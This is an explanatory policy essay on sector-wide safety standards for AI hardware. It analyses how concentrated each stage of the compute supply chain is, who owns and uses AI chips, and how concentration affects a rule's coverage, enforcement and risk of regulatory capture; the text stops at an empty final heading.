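# Sector-based safety standards for AI hardware and the concentration of computing power

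## What a sector-wide standard is and how AI computing power is supplied

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) runs on specialised chips, and a developer needs thousands of them, wired together, to train a leading model. This computing power, or compute, comes from a small group of companies. One Dutch firm builds the machines that print the finest circuits, one Taiwanese firm fabricates most of the chips, a handful of companies design them, and a few cloud providers own much of the hardware and rent it out. Some researchers and policy writers see this concentration as an opportunity for regulation, because one set of safety rules for these firms could reach nearly all advanced AI without a regulator having to find and inspect every model or user.

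The claim combines the questions of how much of the world's compute such rules would cover in practice and what they could usefully require of companies that make or rent out hardware. Both answers depend on what the rules contain and what each company does.

### The four parts of a standard

In *Regulation's Four Core Components* (The Regulatory Review, 2012), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese breaks regulatory tools, which go by many names, into four components: a regulator, a target, a command and consequences. A sector-wide standard has all four. It binds every firm at a given stage of an industry to the same requirements. The firms might be, for instance, all companies that design accelerators, the chips built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. Someone checks whether they comply, and a firm that doesn't faces a penalty, such as a fine or the loss of its licence.

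Non-governmental bodies can also be regulators. Coglianese's examples include the International Organization for Standardization and the American Chemistry Council, a trade association, and he notes that one body may write a rule while another enforces it. A rule can prescribe a means (install this equipment), an end (keep pollution below this level), the disclosure of information, or only that the firm draw up its own plan. An inspector can easily confirm that a chip contains a required security circuit, but that requirement may be out of date when the next generation of chips arrives. A requirement to prevent the theft of AI models stays relevant for longer, but compliance is much harder to inspect.

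A sector-wide standard must be met by every firm in the sector, and one firm's compliance can't offset another's failure. Coglianese also discusses emissions trading, which does allow offsetting: the regulator caps the whole sector's pollution and lets plants trade permits, so a clean plant can make up for a dirty one. A sector-wide standard suits risks such as chip smuggling, where one careless supplier can undermine the precautions of all the others.

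### Rules on models, uses and companies

Legislators have mostly targeted AI models or their uses rather than hardware. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required safety plans from the developer of any model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the reasons for such a threshold: within a given type of model, training compute correlates strongly with capability, it is fairly easy to measure, and small developers fall below the threshold automatically.

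Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the trigger becomes less suitable over time. Their main example is o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before it answers, and which performs better when it has more computing time to do so. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ threshold. The operations are also hard to count, because a regulator must decide whether to include the compute that generated synthetic training data, or the compute lost when a run failed and restarted from an earlier point. Lawmakers have tried to make the rules adaptable. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission amend its thresholds, while California's later law, SB 53, requires an annual reassessment.

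Rules on uses apply to whoever uses AI for a particular task, not to its developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that this spares developers much, because compliance costs deter their potential customers. They would regulate large AI developers as companies, with the rules triggered by a measure such as annual spending on AI research, and they count five to ten such firms in the United States. A proposal on Lawfare, a website on law and national security, goes further. It calls for a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind all frontier AI developers, subject to appeal to a government supervisor and then to the courts.

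The Lawfare proposal is a sector-wide standard for developers. A hardware standard applies the same approach further up the supply chain, to the firms that sell or rent out the machines. It could therefore reach a developer still unknown to regulators, provided the developer gets its compute from one of those firms.

### From lithography machine to AI developer

The path of a single Nvidia accelerator shows where such a standard could apply. Nvidia is the American company whose graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most widely used AI chips.

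A chip's circuits start in a lithography machine, which projects a pattern onto a silicon disc called a wafer. Making the latest generations of chips requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. According to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, only the Dutch company ASML has brought an EUV machine to market; the other two large lithography firms, Nikon and Canon, have not. ASML itself depends on specialist suppliers, and it holds 24.9% of a Carl Zeiss optics subsidiary that makes parts for its machines.

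The machine is used in a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The foundry turns blank silicon wafers into working circuits. TSMC of Taiwan is the leading foundry company, and Samsung and Intel are the other firms working at or near the leading edge. A new plant takes years to build, and only a very large producer can earn back the cost.

Accelerators need data to reach the processor quickly, so they carry high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips right beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron each design and manufacture their own high-bandwidth memory. A packaging plant cuts the wafer into individual chips, mounts processor and memory together, encloses them and tests the result. Nvidia uses a TSMC packaging technique called CoWoS. Contract packagers such as ASE and Amkor still handle much of the work on simpler chips, but the OECD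 reports that TSMC, Samsung and Intel are doing more of the advanced packaging themselves.

Chip design comes first, since the foundry needs a finished design before it can start. Nvidia owns no foundry. It designs the chip's architecture and develops the software that makes the chip usable, above all CUDA, the programming environment in which much AI code runs. Nvidia states in its annual report for fiscal 2026 that more than half of its engineers work on software. AMD is its closest rival in GPUs. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design accelerators mainly for their own data centres, and in China, Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu have begun to produce their own. All designers rely on specialised design software and ready-made circuit blocks, mainly from Cadence, Synopsys and Arm.

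Next, contract manufacturers build the accelerator into a larger machine. Nvidia names Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet among the companies that assemble and test its products. One of its current systems combines 72 GPUs with 36 general-purpose processors and liquid cooling. Nvidia's direct customers include server makers, system integrators and distributors. Anyone who wants to trace chips therefore has to account for the fact that Nvidia does not always sell to the firm that will run them.

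Most accelerators then go into data centres, where the owner adds power, cooling and fast networks. The largest owners, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, are called hyperscalers. They compete with Oracle and with smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, such as CoreWeave, Crusoe, Nebius and Lambda. At the end of the supply chain, AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral train models and run them for customers, mostly on someone else's hardware.

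The order is less tidy in practice. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used an automated search of more than 13,000 public documents to chart the links among some 9,700 organisations. It describes the result as a network because firms hold several positions at once and some links run in circles. The map is partial, since the data leave out private deals and are densest around large model developers. Google, for example, designs accelerators, owns data centres, rents out capacity and trains its own models. Nvidia has invested in CoreWeave, has agreed to buy any capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell through 2032, and supplies chips to CoreWeave's competitors.

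Because one company can fill several of these roles, a standard's definitions have to be based on activities (designing, owning, operating) rather than commercial transactions. A duty that applies when a company sells a chip would miss an accelerator that Google designs for itself and never sells, and a duty to check customers would miss a company that trains models on its own machines and has no customers for them.

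### The case for governing AI through compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) set out the argument in its present form. Its nineteen authors, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, credit Tim Hwang with an early version in 2018. They argue that rules on the use of AI cannot prevent the worst harms alone. Once a developer has trained a model, anyone who obtains its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can run a copy on modest hardware that is very hard to detect. Even a single small-scale use can do great damage, for example if a model helps someone design a pathogen. The paper therefore argues for regulating development too, through an input that a regulator can control. Haydn Belfield, one of the lead authors, advised regulators to "look upstream to compute" in *Artificial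 intelligence*, the University of Cambridge's announcement of the paper.

Compute qualifies, on their account, because it has four properties.

Large clusters of AI chips are detectable because of their size and power use. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and it sits in a building the size of several football fields that needs permits and a grid connection. Systems have since grown larger, and Nvidia's annual report describes some that link hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Sastry and colleagues concede that an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. Satellite images also don't show which computations run inside a building, and most large data centres do ordinary computing.

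Compute is also excludable, which means whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary. Two users cannot run the same chip at full capacity at the same time. By contrast, anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost once they are public. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Chips are quantifiable because people can count them. Each type has a known speed, memory capacity and communication bandwidth, so a regulator can work out what a cluster is able to do. The authors distinguish this from measuring the compute used to train a particular model, which helps the case for a hardware standard. The counting problems that Ball and Ramakrishnan list concern training runs and do not affect an inventory of chips, but they would apply to a standard that requires cloud providers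 to report large training runs.

The fourth property, concentrated supply, reinforces the other three. New chips can come from only a few producers, and competitors cannot enter quickly because the machinery took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Sastry and colleagues call this concentration an empirical fact that could change. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, recommends that states actively keep the chip supply chain concentrated so that inspectors have fewer facilities to watch.

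Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties and data, algorithms and talent lower on most of them, but these ratings are their own judgement, not the result of a test. They sketch twelve policy mechanisms, which they describe as exploratory, and disagree among themselves about which would be desirable. They do not propose a single standard for the whole hardware sector. They also expect compute to become somewhat less governable each year, as better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed for a given capability. The most advanced models should remain governable through compute for longer, so long as developers keep gaining from larger training runs.

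The authors propose five guardrails. Regulators should exclude small-scale AI computing and all non-AI chips. The authors estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022, and that 10²⁶ operations would then have cost a cloud customer at least $100 million, which puts consumers, university laboratories and start-ups well outside the rules. Regulators should also protect privacy, ideally with techniques that reveal only whether a computation complied. They should reserve controls on compute for harms so large that nobody could compensate for them afterwards, review thresholds at least once a year, and accept legal safeguards such as judicial review. The authors acknowledge that excluding small-scale computing would exempt a dangerous specialised model that needed as little computing as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took fewer than 10²³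 operations.

### What "safety" could cover

People who call for safety standards on AI hardware have at least four aims in mind, and each would lead to a different standard.

One aim of a sector-wide standard is to secure the hardware and the data centres. Chip designers and data-centre owners would have to meet requirements against hacking and espionage, because thieves who copy a model's weights escape the rules that bound its developer. Sastry and colleagues warn that some safety features, such as a mechanism that lets a regulator switch off a chip remotely, could undermine this security because attackers could target them.

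Another is to know who trains large models. Most developers rent their chips, so cloud providers are well placed to find out through customer checks like those banks already perform.

A third aim is to stop diversion, the movement of chips to buyers whom a government has barred. Governments usually do this through export controls, which forbid companies to send listed goods, software or technical knowledge to certain countries or customers without a licence. Since 2022, the United States has applied such controls to accelerators above set performance thresholds and to chipmaking equipment, chiefly to keep them from China. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that these controls depend on abilities they do not provide, such as confirming who uses a chip after its sale or preventing a barred customer from renting the same compute. A standard for chip designers and distributors,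 perhaps including a registry of chips, would try to provide those abilities. Licences can already carry such conditions. Nvidia reports that a February 2026 licence to sell small amounts of its H200 chip to certain Chinese customers requires an inspection in the United States before shipment.

The last aim is to make agreements between states verifiable. Two governments that promised to limit the training of very powerful models would each want proof that the other was complying, without revealing military or commercial secrets. Hardware might provide that proof if inspectors could tell training apart from the everyday running of models. *The Closing Window* notes that the necessary mechanisms are still prototypes and demonstrations, and would have to withstand attacks by states.

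Stopping the diversion of chips may make agreements harder to check. Sastry and colleagues expect that a country cut off from advanced chips will have stronger reasons to build its own supply chain, and the standard would not cover chips from that chain unless the country agreed to adopt it.

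## How few firms there are at each stage of supply

Some stages of the AI compute supply chain have far fewer firms than others. ASML alone sells EUV machines, three companies dominate memory, and dozens rent out accelerators. A standard can cover most of the world's compute by binding only a few companies if it applies at a stage where there are few firms or where the largest ones hold most of the business.

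### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities commonly use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of all firms' percentage market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100. In their 2023 merger guidelines, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission classify markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

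Contract chipmaking is far above that line. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), from a Taiwanese market research firm, gives these revenue shares for the second quarter of 2026: TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC of China 5.4%, UMC of Taiwan 3.9% and the American company GlobalFoundries 3.2%. Their squares are 5,256, 35, 29, 15 and 10, which add up to about 5,350. The remaining foundries are all smaller than GlobalFoundries and can add fewer than 30 points in total. TSMC accounts for 98% of the index, so whether Samsung or SMIC comes second hardly affects it. Contract chipmaking is more concentrated than a market split evenly between two firms, which would score 5,000.

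Counterpoint Research's newer *Q3 2026 Highlights* puts TSMC's share at 75% in the third quarter, which raises the index to about 5,700. Counterpoint's count differs slightly from TrendForce's, and had already put TSMC at 73% in the second quarter.

The result also depends on how the analyst defines the market. IDC (2026), another research firm, expects TSMC to have a share of only 44% in 2026, apparently because it measures a broader market, "Foundry 2.0", that includes the output of companies that make their own chips. Even so, TSMC's share alone would put that market above 1,800, since 44² is 1,936.

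All these figures include chips for phones, cars and household appliances. Anyone setting a standard for AI hardware would need to know what share of AI chips TSMC makes, but the company's accounts show only what share of its business comes from AI and similar work. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI accelerators, brought in 68% of TSMC's sales in the third quarter of 2026, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ*.

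Data on who owns AI chips give a rough figure for how concentrated their fabrication is. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, covers accelerators designed by Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei. TSMC fabricates the leading accelerators of the four American companies. Huawei sells almost entirely within China, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the total compute, some of it Nvidia hardware. TSMC must therefore have made around 95% of the compute that Epoch AI tracks, which would put the index above 9,000.

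### The other stages

In EUV lithography the index is 10,000, because ASML has no competitor.

High-bandwidth memory is harder to measure because market researchers often combine it with DRAM, the ordinary working memory it is made from. UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* gives TrendForce's revenue shares for all DRAM in the third quarter of 2026: Samsung 37.8%, SK Hynix 28.7% and Micron 20.6%. These shares give an index of about 2,700, or slightly over 2,800 if a single company held the rest. High-bandwidth memory alone is probably more concentrated. If the same three companies are its only suppliers, its index is at least 3,333, the score for three equal firms.

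IDC reports that TSMC has raised its capacity target for CoWoS, the advanced packaging technique that Nvidia uses, to 125,000 wafers a month. Counterpoint Research reports that demand for advanced packaging still exceeds supply, which makes packaging a bottleneck. These figures don't show how much of the advanced packaging market TSMC controls, because IDC reports capacity instead of market share.

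Among accelerator designers, Nvidia supplies most of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. Google's TPU chips supply about a fifth. If Nvidia's share is just over half, these two companies alone bring the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration to 2,900, and a larger Nvidia share would raise it.

Cloud rental is the least well measured stage. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calls Amazon, Microsoft and Google "almost certainly the top three AI clouds" but gives no rental shares. Chip ownership is a poor proxy for rental share, because Meta owns about a tenth of the world's AI compute and has no cloud business, while Google keeps about half of its capacity for itself. CoreWeave is by far the largest of the smaller specialist clouds, or neoclouds. It has cited an outside estimate that it is bigger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined.

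| Stage | Date | Measure | Largest firms | HHI (approximate) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | To date | Suppliers on the market | ASML, the only one | 10,000 | OECD |
| Contract chipmaking, all chips | Q3 2026 | Revenue | TSMC 75%, Samsung 6.4%, SMIC 5% | 5,700 | Counterpoint Research |
| Memory, all DRAM | Q3 2026 | Revenue | Samsung 37.8%, SK Hynix 28.7%, Micron 20.6% | 2,700–2,850 | UDN |
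| Advanced packaging | 2026 | Capacity target | TSMC, 125,000 CoWoS wafers a month | No shares | IDC |
| Accelerator design | End of 2025 | Compute sold | Nvidia over half, Google about a fifth | At least 2,900 | Epoch AI |
| Ownership of accelerators | End of 2025 | Compute owned | Google about 25%; five largest 71% | 1,150–1,600 | Epoch AI |
| Cloud rental | 2026 | Ranking only | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | No shares | Epoch AI |

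An index calculated separately for each market doesn't reflect that some companies, such as Samsung and Google, work at several stages. It also leaves out cross-shareholdings and investment partnerships, which the OECD finds are increasingly common in AI infrastructure. The whole chain therefore has fewer independent companies than the table suggests.

### Who owns the chips

The ownership figures are estimates because companies rarely disclose how many accelerators they buy. Epoch AI works mainly from what the chip designers report. It uses their revenue and average prices to estimate how many chips they sold, then divides those chips among the buyers.

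Nvidia's sales are difficult to divide among buyers because it has many customers and often sells through server makers. It has said repeatedly that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among individual companies using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. Analysts had put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024, but if that figure had stayed constant, Nvidia's share of Meta's capital spending would have fallen in 2025, during an AI building boom. Epoch AI therefore raised the estimate to about 13%.

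It also corrects for hyperscalers' discounts. If hyperscalers buy a fraction h of all chips and pay a fraction d less than other customers, each dollar they spend buys (1 − hd)/(1 − d) times as many chips as an average dollar. If h is one half and d is between 5% and 10%, they get 3% to 6% more chips than they would if chips were divided in proportion to spending.

Epoch AI uses different methods for other owners. CoreWeave disclosed that it had 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024. Epoch AI calculates from the growth in both over that year that each added GPU needed about 1.5 kilowatts, including the equipment around it. It uses that figure as a starting point to estimate how many chips CoreWeave added as its power capacity grew later. It assigns the chips that Google and Amazon design to those companies and treats Huawei's customers as one Chinese group.

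To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of the H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion ignores differences in memory and software, which can matter as much as raw speed when a chip runs a finished model for users.

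Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of tracked compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. An earlier Epoch AI summary put the share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%. Revisions can therefore change the share by several percentage points, but both versions show a rise. The data leave out the accelerators that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which are far fewer than Google's and Amazon's. The Chinese total covers only official purchases.

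Google is the largest owner of AI compute in the world, with the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the total. Its own TPUs account for almost 4 million of these, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Google would rank lower if only Nvidia chips were counted. The research firm Omdia estimated that Google bought 169,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) in 2024, while Microsoft bought 485,000 and Meta and Amazon also bought more than Google. A regulator who relied on Nvidia's customer records would therefore badly underestimate Google's compute.

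Ownership is the least concentrated of the supply stages with usable market-share data. Google has about 25%, Meta about 10%, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together about 36%. If none of those three is larger than Google, and no other owner is larger than CoreWeave at about 4%, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index must lie between roughly 1,150 and 1,600, below the US threshold for a highly concentrated market.

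The HHI was designed for judging mergers, however, and a rule-maker is more interested in how many firms a rule must cover to reach a given share. At the foundry stage, one company accounts for 72.5% of contract chipmaking and nearly all AI chips. Among owners, the top five companies hold 71%. Five is still few enough to inspect, but the other 29% is split among many neoclouds, Chinese companies and others, and Epoch AI has no full breakdown of it.

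### How much of it frontier developers use

Owning chips and using them are different things, and the developers of the most capable models use less of the world's AI compute than their prominence suggests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute available to five of them in December 2025, whether owned or rented:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval |
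|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The median estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, but some of those chips had not yet been installed. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and the five developers used 38% of them. If it takes six months, only about 12 million were running, and the share rises to about half. Epoch AI thinks the share was more likely less than half.

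Google and Meta, which together own about a third of the total, account for much of the difference. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that use Google's Gemini models. DeepMind shares the other half with internal systems such as those that recommend content. According to outside estimates for mid-2025, Meta divided its compute about equally between frontier AI and the systems that choose posts and adverts. Smaller developers train their own language models, many companies run models whose weights are public, and others use accelerators for images, biology or robotics. The estimates also leave out the compute that cloud companies use to offer OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own services, which might add up to 5% of the world total.

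OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of the world's compute is likely to grow. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. In a simple projection by Epoch AI, if the two firms hold 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, they would reach 40% in about two and a half years and about 80% within five. Epoch AI doubts that this can last without a dramatic acceleration in chip production and economic growth.

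For now, a standard for all large owners of accelerators would cover a great deal of hardware that runs adverts and recommendations. It would also apply to OpenAI and Anthropic only indirectly, because they rent nearly all their compute.

### Fabrication concentrates while chip design spreads

TSMC's lead has grown quickly. TrendForce put its share at 62.3% in the second quarter of 2024, according to the Taipei Times (2024), and at 70.2% a year later, according to Evertiq's *2Q25 foundry revenue surges 14.6%* (2025). Growth then slowed, with ANI (2026) reporting a rise from 72.3% to 72.5% between the first and second quarters of 2026. Counterpoint's series shows the same ten-point gain, from 65% in mid-2024 to 75% in the third quarter of 2026, with growth speeding up again at the end.

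TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) points out that two of TSMC's challengers, Intel and Samsung, brought products made with 2-nanometre processes, the newest generation, to market before TSMC did. Intel's Panther Lake laptop processor and Samsung's Exynos 2600 phone processor are chips that each company makes for itself. Winning outside customers is harder. Samsung's share of contract chipmaking fell in the third quarter, and Counterpoint says the company still has to improve its 2-nanometre yield (the proportion of usable chips on each wafer).

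Accelerator design, by contrast, is becoming less concentrated. Google took delivery of about 2 million TPUs a year in 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI cites forecasts of more than 4 million for 2026. Until recently Google kept them all and rented them out, but Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth from Broadcom, which helps Google design TPUs and supplies them. Epoch AI expects Anthropic to own 10% to 20% of the TPUs made in 2026. A single campus in Indiana that Anthropic uses has Amazon Trainium chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s. AMD sells most of its AI GPUs to Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. In China, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI compute, at least by rated speed.

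There are more designers to regulate than a few years ago, though Nvidia is still growing fast. It shipped almost three times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024, and the hyperscalers' share of its sales grew in 2025 even as Google and Amazon expanded their own chip programmes. A rule that named only Nvidia would already miss most of Google's compute, and it would miss more with each successful new chip from another designer.

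This change would affect a rule at the foundry stage less, because most of the new designers, with Huawei the main exception, compete with Nvidia for customers but use the same foundry, TSMC. IDC lists Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom as the customers driving demand for advanced chipmaking, and TrendForce reports that orders for both GPUs and custom accelerators have filled TSMC's most advanced production lines.

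### Revenue, units and compute

Google's TPUs are a small or large part of the AI chip market depending on whether one measures spending, number of chips or computing power. Google paid about $12–13 billion for TPUs in 2025, when Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $200 billion, so TPUs made up about 6% of the two combined. In 2024 Google received about 2 million TPUs and Nvidia sold about 2.8 million data-centre GPUs, so TPUs made up about 40% of the combined number of chips. TPUs provided about a fifth of all the AI computing power that Epoch AI had counted by the end of 2025.

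The periods differ, but that explains only part of the gap. Nvidia's revenue includes its profit margin and a good deal of networking equipment. Google's figure covers little more than the chips, and Epoch AI thinks Google's total spending on TPU data centres was several times higher. Chip counts are misleading in the opposite direction because they count weak and strong chips equally. The average TPU delivered so far has less computing power than one H100, while CoreWeave's 520,000 GPUs have about as much as 852,000 H100s.

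The measure a regulator needs depends on the rule's purpose. Coverage, the share of the world's AI compute that a rule binds in practice, has to be measured in computing power, since that determines what a developer can train. A chip registry or a system for checking chip locations has to handle every chip, so its workload depends on the number of chips. Revenue is the best guide to bargaining power, including whether a supplier could pass compliance costs on to its customers.

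A requirement to build a security feature into new accelerators would not affect those already in use, so its coverage also depends on the age of the chips. The world's stock of compute tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of that year. A requirement that took effect in January 2025 could have covered that much by December. The older third will not go out of use soon. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave will retire none of its capacity in 2026, because customers still want the older GPUs.

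## What changes when a rule has only a few firms to bind

A regulator with the budget for 100 inspections a year can visit each of five firms 20 times, or each of 50 firms twice. Concentration therefore saves money, and it should also improve compliance because frequent visits make a breach harder to hide. The saving is smaller where one firm runs many sites. An inspector counting Amazon's chips, for example, still has to go to every data centre.

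### Agreement, refusal and control of a hub

A small number of firms can also agree on a common rule more easily. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why. Every firm gets a shared benefit, such as public trust in the industry, whether or not it helped pay for it, so each is tempted to leave the cost to the others. In a small group, unlike a large one, members notice when one of them doesn't contribute, and one member may gain enough to pay the whole cost itself. Nvidia, for example, might fund a laboratory for testing chip security even if AMD paid nothing.

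Olson's reasoning holds only for benefits that the firms want, but these can include benefits that harm everyone else. Between 1998 and 2002, for example, a group of memory makers fixed the price of DRAM. The OECD lists Samsung, Hynix and Micron among them, the same three companies that now supply high-bandwidth memory. Samsung and Hynix paid $485 million in US fines, and Samsung executives went to prison. The OECD thinks collusion is less likely at the leading edge of AI hardware, where technology changes fast and one firm usually leads, than in older products that have become interchangeable.

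Concentrated suppliers can also enforce a rule by refusing to serve those who break it. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman analysed this strategy in *Gatekeepers* (1986). A gatekeeper is someone who can stop another person's misconduct by withholding cooperation, as an accountant can by refusing to sign false accounts. Kraakman argued that the law should make gatekeepers liable only when penalties on the wrongdoers are too weak to deter them and the gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to step in. The gatekeepers must also be able to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost and to stop it whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has. Concentration makes misconduct easier to stop, because a developer turned away by three large cloud providers has few other sources of computing power. It helps much less with detection, because a chip designer that sells through server makers may not know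 who runs its chips.

Governments also gain from this concentration. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman describe networks in which most connections pass through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch the traffic (the "panopticon effect") or cut off an opponent (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their cases is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. The US Treasury used SWIFT's data to trace terrorist money after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. The hubs in AI hardware are spread across several countries. Most leading chip designers are American, but ASML is Dutch and TSMC is Taiwanese, so to control those two hubs the United States needs their governments' help or a law that applies to American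 technology abroad.

### A simple model of coverage

A rule's coverage depends on how large each firm is, whether the law can reach it and how well it complies:

Coverage = s₁r₁c₁ + s₂r₂c₂ + … + sₙrₙcₙ

Here s is a firm's market share, r is 1 if the firm is within legal reach and 0 otherwise, and c is its rate of compliance. The table applies the formula to two imaginary markets with invented numbers. The fifty small firms have a lower compliance rate because the regulator visits each of them less often.

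| Invented market | Firms out of reach | Compliance of the others | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five firms (40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 10%) | None | 95% | 95% |
| Five firms | One with 10% | 95% | 85.5% |
| Five firms | The one with 40% | 95% | 57% |
| Fifty firms (2% each) | None | 80% | 80% |
| Fifty firms | Five | 80% | 72% |
| Fifty firms | Twenty | 80% | 48% |

The rule works better in the concentrated market until the largest firm escapes it. Losing that firm takes as much of the market out of the rule's reach as losing twenty of the fifty small firms. The regulator cannot make up the loss elsewhere, because perfect compliance by the other four firms would add only three percentage points.

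Concentration also makes a rule's coverage less predictable. Suppose the rule can reach every firm, and each firm independently either complies in full, with probability p, or does not comply at all. Coverage then averages p in any market, but its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p) × HHI/10,000), where HHI is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration. If p is 90%, the standard deviation is about 15 percentage points in the five-firm market, which has an HHI of 2,650, and about 4 in the fifty-firm market, which has an HHI of 200.

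A rule at an early stage of supply, such as the foundry, looks attractive in this model because TSMC makes nearly all AI chips. But if the rule concerns who uses the chips, it works only as long as someone can trace them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the rule binds 95% of fabrication, that each chip then changes hands three times, and that reliable records survive each handover for 90% of the chips. The regulator can then trace only 0.95 × 0.9³, or 69%, of all chips to their users. A feature built into the chip avoids this loss because it stays with the chip, unless an owner disables it. Rental is harder to follow than resale because the user can change within an hour without the chip moving.

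### What a dominant firm can do with a rule

A regulator relies on a dominant firm for much of its knowledge about the product. Nvidia's engineers can estimate how a security circuit would affect a chip's speed and cost, but few outsiders can check their estimates. Similar dependence led the US aviation regulator to leave much of the certification of Boeing's aircraft to Boeing's own employees. When Nvidia objects to compulsory chip tracking, officials will find it hard to tell whether its objections are technical or commercial.

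Such a firm can also bargain, because governments need what it makes. No regulator could credibly threaten to close TSMC's plants over a breach, since that would stop most of the world's production of AI chips. Rules can also change under pressure from a firm. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

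Firms may pass the cost of compliance on to customers, but a monopolist does not always pass on more than a competitive industry would. In the textbook model, n identical firms choose how much to produce and face a straight-line demand curve. The price then rises by n/(n + 1) of any cost that a rule adds to each unit, which is half under monopoly, five-sixths with five firms and nearly all of it with fifty. Other demand curves can give the opposite result. If a 1% price rise always reduces sales by the same percentage, a monopolist raises its price by more than the added cost.

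Fixed costs do more to protect the dominant firm. A compliance programme that costs $100 million adds $20 to each chip for a company that sells five million of them, but $2,000 for an entrant that sells 50,000 (again, invented numbers). An incumbent may therefore welcome an expensive rule. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, and George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) treats the exclusion of newcomers as one of its main forms. Olson's argument helps explain why capture happens, since a few firms with much at stake organise more easily than millions of customers.

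Private standards can exclude newcomers in the same way. In 1980 American makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote against plastic conduit, a competing product. Many states and cities adopt the association's electrical code as law, so the vote kept plastic conduit out of much of the market. The steel producers claimed immunity from antitrust (competition) law, but the Supreme Court rejected the claim in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988).

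### One flaw in every chip

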